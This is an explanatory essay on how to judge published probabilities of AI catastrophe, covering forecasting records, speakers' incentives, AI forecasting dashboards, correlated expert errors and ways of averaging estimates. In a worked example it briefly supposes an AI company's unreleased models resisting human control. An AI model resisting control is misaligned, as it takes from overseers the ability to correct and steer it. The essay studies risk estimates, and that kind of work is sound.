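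The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule helps with forecasting human extinction, because there is no trend to continue and "no change" just means that it won't happen.

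The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to believe. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. If the most accurate group had been unusually worried or calm about AI, a listener would have had a reason to raise or lower her own estimate accordingly. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

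Of the 172 questions, 134 are still open, so a link may yet appear. The next batch resolves in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1.

Even then, the experts would have shown only that they understand the pace of AI, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on more than that. Ruth and Owen, the engineers who both arrived at 12%, disagreed about how soon superintelligence would come and what it would do. A good forecasting record on benchmarks would help a listener choose between their dates, but not between their 80% and 15% estimates of the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone.

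*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar limit in the records of people who have predicted AI well. The best-known example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly predicted that programs for predicting text would become chatbots and then agents, and he was roughly right about how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. His forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed, and Nardo argues that these subjects are becoming more important to how AI turns out. A listener might therefore trust Kokotajlo on when an AI system will be able to do a given job, but give his view no special weight on whether governments will restrain the companies building it.

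### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's public predictions about dangerous technology go back more than 25 years, so he has a long record to check. His 2022 essay treating death from misaligned AI as nearly certain frightened many readers. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that they shouldn't give his estimate more weight than they would give any other smart person's after long thought about the subject.

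His two clearest examples are old. In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers with modest computers finding some deep insights and building a system that could rewrite its own code and would then transform the world very quickly. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, both of which have since proved central to AI progress. Garfinkel grants that Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points, and that Hanson had praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

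His remaining examples depend on judgments that a reader might not share. He thinks Yudkowsky's early arguments about AI had too many gaps to support a credence of around 50%, which Yudkowsky recalls holding in the early 2010s. In particular, they depended on AI improving very suddenly, an idea that many researchers had abandoned by 2022. That idea looks less dated now that Christiano, who long expected gradual progress, puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds.

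Garfinkel calls his examples of Yudkowsky's misses cherry-picked and says that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the opposite practice by Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who had little success applying Newton's ideas to the economy but did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. A success rate can't be worked out from hits alone or misses alone. Garfinkel's examples are still enough to rebut the idea that Yudkowsky's record is so good that people should simply adopt his number.

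Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied under Garfinkel's post that people who break new ground end up with mixed records, and that many others have no embarrassing predictions only because they never made a bold one. He thought people should defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than almost anyone else's, while allowing for overconfidence, because pioneers are mainly useful for showing which ideas to take seriously. Another commenter called Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, but advised readers to take away "we're probably doomed" rather than "99% chance of doom".

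Ngo also suspected that the comparison was unfair. Some people report the credence they reach from the arguments alone, and others report one they have already adjusted towards what everyone else thinks. The first group will look more overconfident even if both groups would make the same bets.

Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually reliable credences. He later added that overconfidence can lead a person to an idea before the evidence supports it. He also conceded that his post hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against Yudkowsky's long experience and role in developing the arguments.

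The commenters then argued about whether the exact credence matters. Ngo thought it rarely changes what people should do. He imagined giving Yudkowsky's key claims a 10% chance of being right, while Yudkowsky gives them 90%. If he halved the 90% to correct for overconfidence and gave the result 30% of the weight, his estimate would rise to 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%, which is only twice his original figure.

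Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave an example in which the credence matters a great deal. Suppose a donor wants to prevent a pandemic that would end humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, this work makes a lasting difference in only one of every 10,000 possible futures. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them, which makes the donation 5,000 times as valuable. One commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real view was closer to 95%, and the donation is 10 times as valuable at 50% as at 95%.

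For someone who has only Yudkowsky's credence, the dispute matters less than it seems. Garfinkel and Ngo both advise against taking it literally, and Ngo's reason for listening to him is the quality of his ideas, which an unexplained number doesn't convey.

### Interests and sincerity

A novice who can't check an expert's record may still be able to find out who pays the expert. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows this should be wary of favourable conclusions in a company's study of its own drug and pay particular attention to unfavourable ones.

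A warning from inside an AI company looks like one of the rare unfavourable studies, because the speaker's employer sells the product he calls dangerous, but the speaker may also gain from it. Harford points out that forecasts attract attention and can build a reputation even if they turn out wrong, and he thinks the attention AI companies get distracts people from dangers such as nuclear war. A prediction that AI could overpower humanity also suggests that the company's technology is very powerful, which may impress investors.

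Alignment researchers also have an interest in high estimates, since their work matters more if the risk is high. According to Goldman, a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funding, and outsiders will struggle to notice. But an employee who speaks out may lose the goodwill of colleagues and managers. A listener can't tell which of these pressures is strongest, so Hubinger's position at Anthropic isn't a good reason to discount his number or to give it extra weight.

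Coxon's interests are clearer, because he gave up equity in Anthropic by leaving. That is good evidence that he believes his warning, but not direct evidence that it is true, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

In the earlier example, a researcher's honest report of 10% multiplied a listener's odds by 1.5 and took her from 2% to 3%. Now suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that he only wants attention, in which case he would have a 50% chance of saying 10% whatever he had seen at work. His report should then take her only to 2.4%. If he gives up a fortune and this convinces her that he is sincere, she should go back up to 3%. Proving his sincerity can't take her any higher, because it removes her doubts about his motives without making what he saw at work stronger evidence.

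A sacrifice can also indicate how strongly someone holds a belief. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might keep his job, while one who puts it at 60% might resign. Coxon gave no number, so his resignation may be the best guide to how high he thinks the risk is. If stronger evidence tends to produce stronger beliefs in people like him, a listener can learn a little more from the warning and the resignation together than from the warning alone.

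A sincere speaker may still choose a number for its effect. Someone who wants governments to act could say 10% while believing something lower. If a listener knew that he always tripled his odds, she could convert 10% to odds of 1/9 and divide by 3 to get 1/27, or about 3.6%. In practice she doesn't know the factor, or even whether he raised or lowered his number. Garfinkel, who opposes misreporting in either direction, notes that very high estimates can lead people to dismiss the whole subject, which would tempt a worried speaker to give a lower figure than he believes. A lower bound such as Hubinger's ">10%" would also let a person with a much higher credence sound moderate without lying.

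### AI forecasters

AI systems have no careers to protect, and they can build a record quickly by answering thousands of questions. In 2026, they caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes the change. A year earlier, the same forecaster had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. By August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

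The main advantage of AI forecasters is speed. In half an hour, an AI agent can do research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. This speed lets an agent base almost every part of a forecast on detailed analysis and on how often similar things have happened before. The author thinks AI still has worse judgment than people, but that judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to believe.

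On September 11, 2026, two days after Hubinger's post, the institute launched a public dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains how the dashboard, called the Automated AI Risk Outlook or AIRO, works:

1. The institute picks the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.
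2. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) adds, it also gives a short rationale and its main sources, so these are not quite bare estimates.
3. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts, with equal weight for each model. The institute repeats the process every week.

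A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel of human experts similar questions in May and June, and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Catastrophe | AI models, September 10, 2026 | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
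| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The dashboard's figures also change from week to week, which may be why Harford, writing a few weeks after the launch, gave a 2050 figure of less than 5%.

All four models' forecasts conflict with Hubinger's ">10%", even though they are about a different event. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed a tenth of humanity by 2050. A 7.5% chance of the broader event therefore implies at most a 7.5% chance of Hubinger's, and probably much less.

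### Does short-run skill carry over?

The main reason to believe the models is their success with questions that resolve within months. That success may not extend to long-run risk, since the short-run accuracy of human participants in the 2022 tournament had no clear connection with their views of long-run risk. The models' greatest strength also helps them less with AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count.

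Even very good forecasters have struggled to predict AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year, but it did.

A listener can partly correct for this error, because the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts for forecasts that assume different speeds of AI progress. Their median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 1% if AI is still no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Someone who trusts the experts about the danger at a given speed, but thinks they are still underestimating the speed, might therefore prefer a figure closer to 5% than to their overall 2%.

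Skill at forecasting rare events is hard to demonstrate even when the answers come quickly. If 100 unrelated disasters each have a 1% chance of happening this year, there is a 37% chance that none will happen. In that case, a forecaster who gave each disaster a 0.1% chance would score better than one who correctly gave each 1%. Reliably telling the two forecasters apart would take many hundreds of such questions, and most forecasting contests have few.

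The models' forecasts may also not be fully independent. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, which both have an interest in what the public hears from their models about AI risk. Each model also runs a web search before answering, and the results may include the institute's own expert surveys or Hubinger's post. Its forecast would then partly repeat estimates the listener has already counted.

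Researchers could test a model's long-range skill by training it only on text from before, say, 1960 and scoring its forecasts of the following decades. This could show whether the model can predict slow changes in technology and politics. But humanity survived those decades, so a model that always put the risk of extinction near zero would score well on that question.

Forecasts of smaller disasters may be more useful. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from ones we can observe, and the dashboard includes forecasts of observable losses. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts think that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by then. Forecasters who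 gave good probabilities for accidents and attacks of this size would have a record on harm from AI as well as on its abilities. A listener would still have to judge how much a disaster that kills 50 people has in common with one that kills everyone.

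## Do many estimates count for more than one?

Many unexplained forecasts may justify little more change in a listener's credence than one does if the forecasters all rely on the same evidence. This matters when a listener can't tell which forecaster to trust and decides to trust a crowd. She might change her credence slightly in response to Hubinger's unexplained 10%, but a lot if ten researchers gave the same figure or if it were the median of a survey with a thousand respondents.

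In an earlier example, a researcher's report of 10% multiplied the listener's odds by 1.5, because it suggested that his company's unreleased models were resisting control. Suppose ten researchers at that company say 10%. They are all judging the same models, so their reports together should raise her odds no more than learning for certain that the models were resisting. That would double her odds, taking her from 2% to 3.9%. The first report takes her to 3% and the second to 3.6%, so the other eight can add only 0.3 points between them. If she instead multiplied her odds by 1.5 for each report, she would end up at 54%, which is far too high.

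### What a crowd of experts is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much a crowd loses when its members tend to make the same mistakes. Take n equally good experts who estimate the same quantity, each with some error. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. It is 0 if one expert's error gives no hint of another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. Together they are worth this many experts with independent errors:

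n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 experts whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two.

The number is so low because averaging removes only the errors that people make separately. If a hundred walkers use copies of one badly drawn map to estimate the distance to a village, some will read the distance as too long and others as too short. Averaging mostly cancels these slips, but the mistake in the map remains. In general, averaging n estimates reduces the variance of the error (its average squared size) to r + (1 − r)/n times a single expert's. The first term corresponds to the mistake in the map and stays the same however many experts are added. Averaging m independent experts would reduce the variance to 1/m of a single expert's, and setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the formula.

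As the crowd grows, its worth approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 experts | Worth of 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

One well-placed person can be as accurate as a very large survey. If the respondents' errors correlate at 0.5, averaging all their estimates gives a typical error about 30% smaller than a single respondent's. A researcher who has seen unreleased models might be that accurate alone, but readers can't tell from the forecast itself.

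The formula also implies that a listener can learn more from one forecaster with independent errors than from many more researchers like those already asked. Ten researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and ninety more of the same kind would raise this only to 2.0. Adding one equally good forecaster whose errors were unrelated to theirs would instead raise it to 2.8, if the listener gave that person enough weight.

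*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects measurements of how closely experts agree. For example, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of economic modelling found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. These figures can't be used directly in the formula, because they compare forecasts rather than errors. Two accurate thermometers rise and fall together even if their small errors are unrelated. But the correlations are still a reason to expect a hundred experts to provide much less information than a hundred independent opinions would.

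### Why forecasters of AI risk may share errors

Broomell and Budescu attribute the correlations to experts seeing the same data, having similar training and discussing their views with each other. All of this applies to AI risk, where many of the worried forecasters have read the same few arguments, work at the same few companies and know each other. Carlsmith, for instance, thanked Hubinger and Christiano for their input. Sceptics also share assumptions, such as the superforecasters' assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

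Using different evidence may not help much either. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between the pieces of information matters most. Two forecasters who follow different AI benchmarks could still make the same mistake, because language models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once.

A large sample didn't remove the error in one forecast about AI and mathematics. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers in autumn 2023 when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. About 250 people answered each question of this type, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance of success by about 2050. Two years later, the median expert on another panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues,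 2025). AI solved one in 2026. Asking another thousand researchers would probably have produced much the same forecast.

Language models may be an even clearer case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from Grace and colleagues' survey. But developers train their models on overlapping text, which probably includes news reports about that survey. If the models' errors correlate at 0.9, together they count for as much as 1.1 independent forecasters.

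Working out r takes many questions with known answers, and there are none about human extinction. Even knowing how much evidence two people share may not be enough. *Combining Overlapping Information*, which studies experts who depend on shared information, uses problems of the following type.

Suppose two people each see 20 tosses of a coin, ten of them shared, and each reports 75% heads. Together they have seen 30 different tosses. If all ten shared tosses were heads, the total is 20 heads, or 67%. If only five of the shared tosses were heads, the total is 25, or 83%. A listener hears "75%" twice in both cases, but the right conclusion is below 75% in the first and above it in the second.

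### What AI researchers answer

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues, and 15% of those they contacted took part. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and answered with a probability.

| What causes the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
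|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to this outcome, so the second version should have received a probability no higher than the first. It received a higher one, as it had in 2022. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach the same chance for every occupation until 2116.

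Some critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part, and Scientific American put their objection in a headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. The median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

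That answers the critics well, but it makes the median less informative. If people who have barely considered the question give the same figure as everyone else, 5% may just be what an educated person says when asked about an alarming possibility. AI Impacts also concedes that the question doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment, and that some respondents had outcomes other than extinction in mind.

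AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the first version doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The survey as a whole had 1,580 respondents. Researchers may have changed their minds less than the median suggests, because people tend to give round numbers. The share who gave at least 10% was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version, and 51% across all three versions in 2024. When that share passes one half, the median can jump from 5% to 10% even if few people change their answers.

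The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. It is therefore weak evidence about whether Hubinger's colleagues agree with him.

The choice of respondents can affect the results more than the choice of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event on AI existential risk, using a slightly altered version of the first question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, so they were not a random sample, and more than two years of AI progress had passed since the 2023 survey.

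*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. We can't tell from this how likely they think an existential catastrophe is, since a person could want a slowdown whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

### The 2026 expert panel

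The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks the same forecasters new questions. In Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
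|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A catastrophe of this size could kill about 800 million people and leave more than seven billion alive. Yet a Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* summarised in Greek, asked whether AI will kill us all and presented answers about a catastrophe of this size as the best available attempt at a forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave such a catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100 and extinction a 3% chance. If the same ratio held in 2026, a 10% chance of catastrophe would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction.

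In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity.

Because the forecasts are conditional on the pace of AI progress, a listener can combine them with her own view of that pace. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of rapid progress and a 30% chance of slow progress, she gets 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2%, or 7.6% by 2100. This leaves out the panel's moderate scenario. She might instead use the experts' probability of rapid progress, which the panel's first white paper, in November 2025, seemed to provide.

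### A vote reported as a probability

In that paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But instead of asking for that probability, they had asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of the progress made.

Two people with very different beliefs could both answer 23%. Suppose Lena thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, so her average forecast for the vote is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%. Marco thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance, but he expects only 50% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. His average forecast is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%.

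The institute sensibly asked about votes, which it can count in 2030 to score the forecasts, whereas people may still be arguing then about how fast AI progressed. After readers pointed out the mistake, it corrected the paper to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The answers still can't be treated as probabilities, though. At least one respondent misread the question and gave his own probability of rapid progress, and others may have done the same. This was one of 18 questions, so the error doesn't undermine the rest of the survey, but a listener shouldn't use the 23% to combine the Wave 9 forecasts.

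### Five different 10% estimates

By November 2026, an attentive newspaper reader could have seen "10%" attached to AI risk many times. The University of Queensland (2026), for example, reported that experts in the Delphi study described earlier gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody acted to reduce them.

| Who said about 10% | Event | Period or condition |
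|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (above 10%) | AI kills all humans | next ten years |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | none |
| 241 language models | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | none |
| LEAP's median expert | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | by 2100, if progress is rapid |
| Delphi experts (above 10%, for each of 18 risks) | for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | next five years, if nobody acts |

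These people may disagree even when their numbers match. LEAP's median expert, without any assumption about the speed of progress, gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. As with the AI models' forecasts, this figure is an upper limit on the implied chance of Hubinger's event, so the table contains a disagreement of at least a factor of five.

### Which average?

Forecasts of AI risk vary so much that the method of averaging them can matter more than the choice of experts. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest.

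An outsider can conclude from the spread of estimates that most of these people are badly wrong, so a single estimate chosen at random deserves little trust. Grace and colleagues also conclude, from the spread in their own survey, that the experts share no strong evidence that makes such outcomes either certain or implausible. But wide disagreement doesn't make errors independent, because people who give very different estimates can all be misled by the same source.

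Suppose five forecasters put the risk at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean is their sum divided by five, and the median is the middle estimate. The geometric mean of the odds, used earlier for two people, is the fifth root of the five odds multiplied together.

| Average | Original five | Lowest falls to 1 in 10 billion | Highest rises to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.4% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
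| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.47% | 0.07% | 1.2% |

"Experts say 12%" and "experts say 2%" could therefore both describe the same five people. The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, while the geometric mean depends heavily on whether someone says one in a million or one in ten billion, a difference hardly anyone can judge. If one of the five says exactly 0%, as some people did in the tournament, the geometric mean falls to zero whatever the other four believe.

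Such tiny estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which groups of college graduates gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million. According to AI Impacts, the group with the low answers had seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

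The median is the least affected of the three by typing errors and exaggeration, but it would stay at 2% even if both worried forecasters moved to 99%. A reader learns more from the shares of people whose estimates are at or above certain levels. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median of 10% doesn't show that large worried minority.

### Which numbers reach the public

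Surveys include people whose answers are unremarkable, whereas the estimates in the news come from people who chose to speak and whom someone thought worth quoting. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) notes two other estimates from autumn 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no stated deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An employee's estimate of 0.5% would have been less newsworthy, and some sceptics, like LeCun, refuse to give a number.

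Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers put the risk at 1%, 30 put it at 10% and 10 put it at 50%. Their median is 1% and their mean is 8.6%. Now suppose journalists quote one researcher from the first group, three from the second and five from the third. The public then sees nine accurately quoted estimates, with a median of 50% and a mean of 31%. A reader who knew how often journalists quoted each group could correct for this by weighting the estimates, counting the single 1% estimate 60 times, for example, but nobody publishes those rates.

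Retelling can also attribute one person's estimate to several people. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article credits Hubinger's figure to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", although the article itself quotes only him giving it.

### Counting one opinion twice

People also learn from each other's estimates before they report their own. A person's independent impression is the credence she reaches from the evidence and arguments alone. Her all-things-considered credence also gives weight to what others believe. This credence is usually the better guide for her own decisions, but it misleads a listener who treats it as a separate opinion.

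Suppose one researcher on a team of ten has studied AI risk and puts it at 10%, while the other nine have independent impressions of 1%. They respect her, so each of them moves halfway to her figure and tells a pollster 5.5%. The poll's average is 5.95%, although the average of the team's independent impressions is 1.9%. Her opinion has 55% of the weight in the poll's average, 10% through her own answer and 45% through her influence on the others. If she then takes the poll as confirmation of her view, part of that confirmation is her own opinion.

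Something like this may have happened in the week of Hubinger's post. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". A Semafor headline said that top AI pioneers had reaffirmed the warning. Hinton had been giving figures of 10% or more long before, so he was hardly just copying Hubinger, but the ten-year period matches Hubinger's post. If he accepted it because of what he had learned himself, his remark is new evidence, but if he was only being polite about a number already in the news, a listener who has updated on Hubinger's post should barely update again.

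A pollster could reduce the problem by asking everyone for both credences and averaging only the independent impressions. For the team of ten, that would give 1.9%.

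## How should a person act on a credence while checking its source?

In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, a writer describes a worried friend who knows far more about AI and the companies that build it, and who has often been right when the writer was wrong. The writer therefore concludes that disaster is more likely than it had seemed, and asks what to do about it.

Most people who took Hubinger's ">10%" seriously had less information, because they didn't know him. Finding out his reasons for the figure would take time, and meanwhile they had to decide whether to change jobs, give money away or carry on as before.

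### Which credence to act on and which to report

Suppose a listener has read the published arguments and, based on those alone, puts the risk at 2%. This is her independent impression. A researcher then tells her that he puts it at 10%. After hearing this, she thinks there is a 50% chance that he is a sound source, in which case she should adopt his 10%. Otherwise, she should stay at 2%. Her all-things-considered credence is the average, 6%.

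The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination*, which calls an independent impression an "inclination", gives an everyday example. A student works through a maths problem and gets 3, but the answer key says 4. She checks her work twice more and still gets 3. She should believe the answer is probably 4, even though her own reasoning gives 3. If she were building a bridge that depended on the answer, she should use 4. But if the publisher asked readers for their own results to find misprints, she should send in 3.

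An independent impression can take account of other people's reasons, and leaves out only the fact that they believe the conclusion. If the student finds her mistake and derives 4 herself, 4 becomes her independent impression, even though the answer key prompted her to check. Similarly, if the researcher explains his 10% and the listener finds his argument convincing, her independent impression rises.

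Michael Aird, in *Independent impressions* (2021), recommends keeping track of both an independent impression, which is a person's credence before they factor in other people's opinions, and an all-things-considered credence, which takes those opinions into account. He tries to feel comfortable reporting his independent impression even when experts disagree with it, but bases his decisions on his all-things-considered credence. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the idea seems to have started with a blog commenter, Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for an independent impression.

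The listener has reason to act on 6%, which takes the researcher's opinion into account. Whether a precaution turns out to be worthwhile depends on what happens, and an informed person's opinion is evidence about what will happen. If she acted on 2%, she would be ignoring that evidence. But if she tells a friend 6%, and the friend has also heard the researcher, the friend may count his opinion twice. She can prevent this by giving both figures, or by giving 2% and saying that it is only her own reading of the arguments.

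Groups can benefit when members report their own impressions. *Six Roles for Inclination* imagines a five-person logic team whose best player solves 90% of problems, while the others each solve 75%. If everyone copies her, the team is right 90% of the time. If the team instead takes a majority vote of the players' own answers, it is right about 93% of the time, provided that one player's mistakes don't make another's more likely. Copying is better when the gap in ability is large. If the best player were right 99% of the time and the others 60%, a majority vote would be right only about 82% of the time.

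Deference can also let the first speaker dominate. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person mixes what they see with the average of the guesses so far:

guess = D × crowd's average + (1 − D) × own observation

The commenter found that the crowd takes longer to reach the right weight as D, the degree of deference, rises, because deference gives early observations more influence on the average. By the formula, the first person's observation makes up 1% of the average after 100 guesses if no one defers, about 11% if everyone gives the crowd 50% of the weight, and about 66% if they give it 90%.

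Some people would let their independent impressions guide at least their choice of work. A commenter under Aird's post suggests that people may have an advantage in work whose value seems plausible to them, because they find it more motivating. A research field also needs people who test unpopular ideas. But someone who spends a year testing an idea she thinks is probably wrong is still acting on her all-things-considered credence about the value of the work, if she believes the test is worth a year.

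### How much weight other people deserve

In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis argues that other people's views should nearly always dominate one's own. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have heard all of each other's reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree except their two opinions, should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% as well, as Elga's equal weight view also implies.

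Lewis advises a person with a question to find the relevant experts, adopt their view if they agree with each other, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Someone who thinks she has new evidence should, according to Lewis, estimate how much it would change the experts' view if they heard it, and change her own view by that much.

Yudkowsky rejects this kind of modesty. One of his examples is an outsider who thinks the Bank of Japan's monetary policy is badly mistaken. A modest outsider would look for reasons why the bank might be right, such as an ageing population that makes growth impossible. Yudkowsky thinks it is fine to work out where a particular institution is likely to fail, conclude that one knows a better policy, and compare that conclusion with what happens. He also suspects that modesty appeals to people partly because of self-doubt and worries about status.

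Lewis replies that people remember the mavericks who were right and forget the many who weren't. He thinks even the best contrarians he knows of are like venture capitalists, who have some big wins but fail more often than they succeed.

Yudkowsky's approach works best when events can correct a mistake. If a central bank changes its policy, people will have some indication within a few years of who was right. A person who wrongly dismisses a risk of extinction may not discover the mistake in time, which is a reason to give other people's views more weight on this question than on most.

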